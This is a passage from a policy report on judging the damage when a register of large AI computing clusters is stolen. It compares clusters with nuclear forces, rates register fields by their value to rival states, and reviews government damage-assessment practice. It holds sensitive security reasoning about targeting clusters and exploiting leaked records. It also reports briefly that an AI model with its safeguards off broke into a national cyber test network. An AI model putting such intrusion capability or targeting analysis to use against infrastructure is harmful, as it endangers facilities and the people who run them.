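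Disclosing nuclear forces was safe because neither side could use the lists to destroy the other's ability to retaliate, and the comparison with nuclear forces depends on that reason. Silos are fixed and visible to satellites, but they can withstand almost anything except a very close nuclear explosion. A submarine is fragile if an enemy finds it, but under the treaty each side disclosed only how many submarines it had and where they were based, and a submarine on patrol could be almost anywhere. Missiles on trucks could leave their declared bases in a crisis.

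Bombers parked at a base have much less protection. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bombers at four airfields with some 117 small drones, according to *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, which Feith presented to the House Intelligence Committee in 2026. The airfields' locations had been public for decades. Russia lost aircraft but could still retaliate with its missiles and submarines.

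A large AI cluster has more in common with the parked bombers than with the silos or submarines:

| | Submarine on patrol | Missile in a silo | Bomber at its base | Large AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it move? | Yes | No | Yes, with enough warning | No, but a copy of the model can |
| Is it hidden? | Yes | No | No | Rarely in the United States, more often in China |
| Is it hardened? | No | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
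| What is left if it is lost? | Other nuclear forces | Other nuclear forces | Other nuclear forces | Other clusters, and all the nuclear forces |

Disclosing locations therefore puts clusters at more risk than silos, especially in a country that depends on two or three large clusters. Disclosing a cluster's location doesn't threaten the country's ability to retaliate, which also matters in the debate over MAIM.

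Unlike a theft, New START was also reciprocal, so each side could check the other's figures and knew what the other had learned. But Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. President Putin complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect them, which is very close to the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. The United States then withheld its own data. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* dates the treaty's last extension to February 2021. That extension ran for five years and has now expired.

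### How China could use stolen records over several years

A state may keep stolen records for years before it has a use for them. In April 2026 Joseph Lin, who runs the cyber company Twenty Technologies, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, how China does this. According to *Taking a Bigger Byte* (Lin, 2026), China combines bulk data from many sources to work out how the United States operates, including which people matter, what they depend on and where a small disruption would have a large effect. Phone records and shipping data may be harmless separately but useful to military planners when combined. Such records help China's spies in peacetime and could help China slow an American response in a crisis over Taiwan.

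A register entry linking an AI developer to a building is of limited use by itself, but a rival state that also held stolen personnel or travel records might use it to work out which people were worth recruiting. Chinese hackers obtained personnel records in the 2015 breach of the Office of Personnel Management, although those records cover government employees and applicants much better than the staff of AI companies.

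Lin also distinguishes hackers who take a dataset and leave from those who stay in a network for years to learn how it works. A hacker who stayed in the network of the agency running a register would get every new filing rather than a single copy of the register. Lin also cites American prosecutions in 2025 of hackers who sold stolen data to several Chinese state customers, so a stolen register might reach others besides the spies who wanted it for recruitment.

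Chip counts would lose their value quickly. If computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, the chips listed in a register stolen today will provide about 16 percent of total capacity in two years and 2.5 percent in four, even if they are all still running. Many of the buildings that house them will still be in use, perhaps with newer chips, so a record of who uses which building could remain valuable for much longer.

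Lin's testimony is better evidence of what China collects than of what it has done with any list of sites, because it describes no case in which China used a stolen site register. Its clearest example of attacks guided by combined data is Israel's campaign against Iranian leaders, which reportedly drew on years of access to communications and surveillance systems. Lin also recommends more American cyber operations against China, which could mean more business for a cyber company.

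### Why the lack of documented use proves little

No known public evidence shows that anyone used the dam, chemical or nuclear records to cause harm. In the chemical case, this is most likely because the intruder never got the files. The lack of evidence is harder to interpret for the dams. A state that wanted the hazard ratings for a war would have no reason to use them in peacetime, and China and the United States have not fought a war since 2013.

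Suppose an assessor thought in 2013 that there was a 50 percent chance that China had obtained the ratings and was keeping them for a war. If it had, the chance that the public would have seen them used by now, without a war, might be 2 percent. After almost 14 quiet years, the assessor's estimate should be

(0.5 × 0.98) / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5) = 0.495

The estimate has barely changed. If there had been a war with a 60 percent chance of revealing any such use, the same silence would have lowered the estimate to 29 percent. Silence doesn't make a secret plan more likely, and an assessor who treats it as a sign of one is making the opposite mistake.

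Officials may also deny having evidence shortly before it appears. On January 6, 1999, a spokesman for the UN Secretary-General said there was "no evidence of any kind" that UNSCOM had assisted American intelligence in Iraq (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999). Two days later, Lippman and Gellman reported that US officials had confirmed the monitoring.

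Iraq is the only one of the four cases in which the state with access to the records soon bombed the country they described. Although an outside analyst had the target list, it is still unclear how many of the 100 targets came from the inspectors' files.

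## Combining the findings into a damage assessment

After a breach, ministers want one judgment about the damage, but the assessor has a separate finding for each column of the register. The assessor can combine these findings only by estimating how much the columns together improve the rival's decisions. Adding up the separate findings may count the same information twice when columns overlap, and may miss the value of a column that is useless alone but matters a great deal when combined with another.

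### Putting a number on better decisions

Decision theory measures this improvement with the value of information. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) defines it by comparing the best expected result a person can achieve with clearer information and with noisier information. For a stolen register, that means:

value of information = expected result of the rival's best choice with the records − expected result of its best choice without them

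Suppose a rival is deciding whether to expand its own AI program and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its competitor's capacity is growing fast. Expanding means a loss of 40, in arbitrary units. Not expanding means a loss of 100 if growth is fast and nothing if growth is slow. Without more information, the expected loss from not expanding is 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the rival expands and accepts the loss of 40.

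Now give the rival an open-source estimate that is right 90 percent of the time. If the estimate is "fast", the rival expands and pays 40. If it is "slow", there is still a 10 percent chance of fast growth, so doing nothing costs 10 on average. Each answer comes up half the time, so the expected cost is

0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25

With a perfect register, the rival would expand only when growth really was fast:

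0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 0 = 20

The register would be worth 20 to a rival that knew nothing, but a rival that already has the open-source estimate gains only 5 by stealing it. An assessor who reported 20 for the second rival would overstate its gain fourfold.

The answer depends heavily on how good the open sources are. If the estimate were right only 70 percent of the time, the theft would add 15. At 60 percent, the estimate would be too poor to help, and the theft would add the full 20. American analysts estimating China's growth are closer to that position than Chinese analysts estimating America's. The register is worth nothing for this decision if the rival has no real choice, for example because export controls prevent it from expanding.

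The rival's gain also differs from the victim's loss. In 5 percent of cases the open-source estimate is wrongly "fast", and the register saves the rival a needless expansion, which adds 0.05 × 40 = 2 to its expected gain. In another 5 percent the estimate is wrongly "slow", and the register cuts the rival's loss from 100 to 40, which adds 0.05 × 60 = 3. The victim may not mind the first gain at all, because it leaves the rival with fewer chips. A strike, by contrast, could harm the victim far more than it benefits the attacker.

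The same arithmetic explains why the values of separate columns can't be added. If exact chip counts and planned capacity would each settle the growth question, each is worth 5 alone, and the two together are still worth 5. A training date and a list of tenants can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values, because someone who wants to interrupt a particular run may need to know both when and where it will take place.

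### How long each field stays useful

Capacity figures go out of date at a rate an assessor can calculate. If capacity keeps doubling, an old copy describes this share of the current total:

share = 2^(−age / doubling time)

Epoch AI puts the growth of total AI computing capacity since 2022 at about 3.3-fold a year, which is a doubling every seven months. A year-old copy would then describe 2^(−12/7), or about 30 percent, of what exists. Growth in chip sales has been slower since 2024, with a doubling time of nine months, so the table gives both:

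| Age of the copy | Share of current capacity, doubling every 7 months | Share, doubling every 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 79% |
| 6 months | 55% | 63% |
| 12 months | 30% | 40% |
| 24 months | 9% | 16% |

A rival can scale up an old figure by the growth rate, but it doesn't know that rate exactly. Epoch AI's 90 percent range for growth at the largest site is 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, so an exact figure scaled up by a year could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI expects its current estimates for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80 percent of the time, or within a factor of about 1.4 90 percent of the time. On these numbers, a stolen figure is no better than Epoch AI's free estimate after about ten months. It would probably lose its advantage sooner, because a real site grows in jumps when a new building opens.

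Locations stay accurate for years. A training date is useful until the run ends, often within weeks of its start. Descriptions of security measures stay accurate until the company changes those measures.

A thief who keeps access to the register avoids most of this decay. With quarterly filings, the thief's newest copy would rarely be much more than three months old and would describe about three-quarters of current capacity. Suppose the rival in the example makes its expansion decision once a year for three years, and a single copy is recent enough to use only for the first decision. Over the three years, the single copy adds 5 and continuing access adds 15. The gap is wider for training dates, since a single copy of a register that followed the Commerce Department's 2024 model would cover only six months of plans.

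Continuing access brings another danger that the value of information doesn't measure. An intruder who can read the register may also be able to change it, and the government would then base its own decisions on false entries.

### Rating the fields for three rivals

The ratings below are for a recent copy of a hypothetical American register that follows the 2024 proposal but adds columns for tenants and chip counts. "Low" means the field would rarely change what the rival does, "medium" means it sometimes would, and "high" means it would change an important decision or make a new action possible. These ratings are judgments, and another assessor could reasonably rate some fields one level higher or lower.

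| Field | Rival with strong satellites and spies | Rival relying on open sources | Rival already at war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Low | Low | Medium |
| Chip count | Low | Medium | Low |
| Tenant | Medium | Medium | High |
| Planned capacity | Low | Medium | Low |
| Planned runs | High | Medium | Low |
| Security measures | High | Low | High |

Location scores low in peacetime because anyone can already find most of the American clusters large enough to be registered. A state at war might want to hit many sites, so a ready-made list would save it time. Location still scores only medium in wartime, because the 2024 threshold would leave out small clusters like Yandex's.

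A state with good satellites and spies would learn little from exact chip counts that it had not already estimated. A rival that relies on open sources would gain more, because the register would correct any wrong assumption about which chips a company buys. A wartime planner would treat a site as the same target whether it held 120,000 or 130,000 H100-equivalents.

The tenant column matters because Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to the leading developers, so a list of big clusters without tenants would include many that have little to do with frontier AI. Public sources name the users of most of the largest American sites, but not all. In June, Epoch AI's table listed no owner or user for a site in Cedar Rapids that it expected to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. Spies might fill such a gap. An open-source analyst might have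 to wait for a news story, but would mostly use the answer to judge which developer was ahead. The column's value is therefore medium for both. It rises to high in a war, when a state may want to cut off a particular developer or military customer, though tenants can move within days.

Planned capacity is the field that bears most directly on the expansion decision in the example. A rival with good satellites gains little from it because it can already watch the buildings go up. The rival that relies on open sources gains more, because the companies' own plans would improve its forecasts for individual sites. A state at war cares mostly about capacity that is already running.

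Planned runs are rated high for the first rival because satellites can't show a run that hasn't started, and because this rival can act on the date, for instance by timing its espionage. The rating falls to low if it already has a source inside the developer. The open-source rival could do little with the warning except strengthen its own networks. The wartime rating is low because it is based on the attacks of 2026, which nobody has linked to a training schedule. A longer war, in which a new model might affect the fighting, would justify a higher rating.

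Companies don't publish their security measures in any detail, and the first and third rivals have the hackers or weapons to exploit that information. The open-source rival has neither, so its rating is low. If it sold the file to a more capable state, the assessor would have to use that state's rating instead.

A useful finding would be that the rival learned little about the clusters' locations and sizes, but gained a training schedule that will be useful for up to six months and descriptions of security measures that will help it until the companies change them. Averaging the first column would give something like "medium", which is less useful because it suggests moderate damage everywhere.

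### Doubt about planted records

All this assumes that the rival believes the file. Suppose instead that it sees a 20 percent chance that the stolen register gives the wrong growth rate because the victim planted it. When the file agrees with the open-source estimate, the rival does what it would have done anyway. When the open sources indicate slow growth and the file indicates fast growth, the chance that growth is really fast is

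(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.31

Doing nothing then costs 31 on average, which is still less than the 40 it costs to expand, so the rival doesn't expand. In the reverse case, the chance of fast growth is 69 percent, and the rival expands despite the file. The file never changes the rival's decision, so the added value falls from 5 to zero. With a 10 percent chance of a false answer, the added value would be 0.9.

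Doubt reduces the file's value so much because the open sources are already good. A rival with no other information would still gain 10 from the file if it had a 20 percent chance of being wrong. Doubt also affects some columns more than others. A rival can check locations and capacities against satellite images, but a competent forger would copy those correctly, so a match is weak evidence that the training dates are genuine. Planned runs and security measures, the columns rated highest for a capable rival, are also the hardest to check.

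Some experimental evidence indicates that suspicion changes what intruders do. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* uses data from a study in which more than 130 professional security testers tried to break into a network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the testers that it might. Decoys combined with a warning changed the testers' behavior most. By analogy, a government might protect its true records somewhat by announcing that some entries are false. But the testers were working in a live network, whereas analysts with a stolen file can spend months checking it. False entries would also confuse any official who didn't know about them, so someone would have to keep a list of them, which would itself be a target for theft.

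### When the victim finds out

Extra information can hurt someone facing an opponent who reacts, though not someone facing only chance, who can always ignore it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, proved that a player whose information improves while everyone else's stays the same cannot be worse off at equilibrium, where each side is doing the best it can given what the other does. The danger to a thief therefore comes from the victim knowing about the theft.

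*Entry and espionage with noisy signals* (Barrachina, Tauman and Urbano, 2014) analyzes a business case that resembles the AI race. A monopolist may build extra capacity to scare off a newcomer, and the newcomer spies on the monopolist before deciding whether to enter the market. If both sides know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits from being spied on, and a newcomer with fairly accurate spies ends up worse off. This is probably because the monopolist can rely on the newcomer to notice the extra capacity. Similarly, a government that knew Beijing was reading its register might want Beijing to see an intimidating list of plans. The comparison is loose, because a newcomer can stay out of a market and make its money elsewhere, while China would probably not give up on advanced AI.

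A thief also risks exposing the theft by acting on what it learned. *Strategically Acting on Information* (2024) models a well-informed player who pretends to be weak so that the opponent won't leave. A rival with a stolen training schedule might likewise hide what it knows by passing up an opportunity that only the schedule could have revealed. It would then use only part of the value counted in the ratings.

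The victim can't move a building quickly, but it can postpone a training run and change its security measures. The fields most valuable to a capable rival are therefore among the easiest to make out of date, if the victim notices the leak. In February 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence accidentally released data on Afghans who had applied to move to the UK. It learned of the release only in August 2023, when someone posted ten people's details on Facebook. If a register leaked and nobody noticed for the same 18 months, the copy would describe about 17 percent of current capacity by the end, but the descriptions of security measures would have been exposed for the whole period.

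### The worth of the records and the chance of theft

An official designing a register also has to consider how likely a theft is:

expected loss = chance of theft × harm if it happens

After a confirmed theft, only the harm is left to estimate. Before a theft, better network security lowers the chance that it happens, while deleting a column lowers the harm it would do. A column with a 2 percent yearly chance of theft and a harm of 50 has the same expected yearly loss as one with a 25 percent chance and a harm of 4. But only theft of the first could be disastrous, so leaving that column out of the register may be the safest choice.

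The chance of a break-in may be rising. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). An easier break-in doesn't make the records more valuable to the thief, so an assessor who raises the value of every column because the network was easy to enter counts the same weakness twice.

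### How governments assess damage

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence set out the main American rules in its June 2014 directive, *Damage Assessments*. The directive requires an assessment to cover ten topics, including how much information got out, how long the exposure lasted, the life cycle of the affected programs, any foreign involvement, and the chance that the information will spread further. Under the U.S. Code, intelligence officials must start the assessment within seven days after the director learns of a significant disclosure. The directive covers classified intelligence, so a register of company filings might fall under another department's rules, but the topics would still be useful.

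The directive distinguishes a damage assessment from an equity review, which identifies the lost information and the agencies and programs it could affect, but contains no analysis or recommendations. An equity review is a sensible first step after a theft, though officials under pressure could easily treat it as a full damage assessment. None of the directive's ten topics explicitly covers what the adversary already knew, so an assessor could address all ten and still report the example's 20 instead of 5.

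After the Afghan leak, which affected about 18,800 applicants and their families, the British government set up a special relocation scheme, and a court order barred the press from reporting the leak or the order itself. In June 2025, *The Independent Policy Review* (Rimmer, 2025) examined the "net additional risk" from the leaked list. The Taliban had already inherited the old government's payroll, medical and biometric records, and neighbors usually knew who had worked for whom. The review found no clear evidence that the Taliban had the list and concluded that it was unlikely to change much if they did. The High Court lifted its order the next month because of the review, according to the judgment published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025).

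Rimmer also suggested that the secrecy and the scheme might have made the list look more valuable than it was. Similarly, a government that hurriedly moved or fortified its clusters after a register leaked could lead a rival that had not yet tried to obtain the file to overestimate its value.

A survey reported by the University of York conflicts with this. In it, 49 people affected by the leak said that a family member or colleague had been killed as a direct result, and 87 percent of respondents reported threats or other personal risks. These are the respondents' own views of the cause, but Rimmer's evidence was often anecdotal too. Both could be right, because a list may add little risk for most of the people on it and still be fatal for someone whose past the neighbors didn't know about. Rimmer noted that the detail varied greatly from entry to entry, as it would in a register where most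 clusters are famous and two or three are not.

The 1999 American assessment of Chinese nuclear espionage is a good model for handling uncertainty. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), the assessment team separated what it knew, what it didn't know, what it couldn't know, what it judged from evidence and what it speculated from experience. It concluded that stolen secrets had probably sped up China's weapons program by helping it avoid less promising designs. But China had also learned from publications, conferences and its own research, and the team wrote that the contribution of each source "cannot be determined". The team had not seen China deploy any new weapons as a result.

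An independent panel reviewed the work and agreed with it. Outside review was useful because the subject was political. The Congressional Research Service's *China* reports that two weeks before the findings came out, President Clinton had said that China had at best marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat in 15 years, and that critics accused the administration of playing down information unfavorable to China and the weapons laboratories. The agency that ran a breached AI register would have a similar reason to find little damage, while an agency seeking a bigger security budget would have a reason to find a lot.

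### Signs of a bad assessment

Someone who receives a finished assessment can check it for these faults:

- It lists what the thief took and whom it affects, then stops.
- It doesn't name a rival, or it gives the same ratings for all of them.
- The assessor wrote down what the rival already knew only after reading the stolen file, when everything in it seemed obvious.
- No finding has an expiry date, so a training schedule and a street map appear equally durable.
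- It treats possession of the file as certain when there is only a suspected intrusion, or as disproved because nobody has seen the file in use.
- It gives one rating for the whole register and doesn't mention the few entries that differ from the rest.
- The office that lost the records wrote it, and nobody outside that office reviewed it.
- It recommends moving or fortifying clusters without comparing the cost with the harm this would prevent.
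- Nobody has revised it since the rival's aims changed, for example because a war began.
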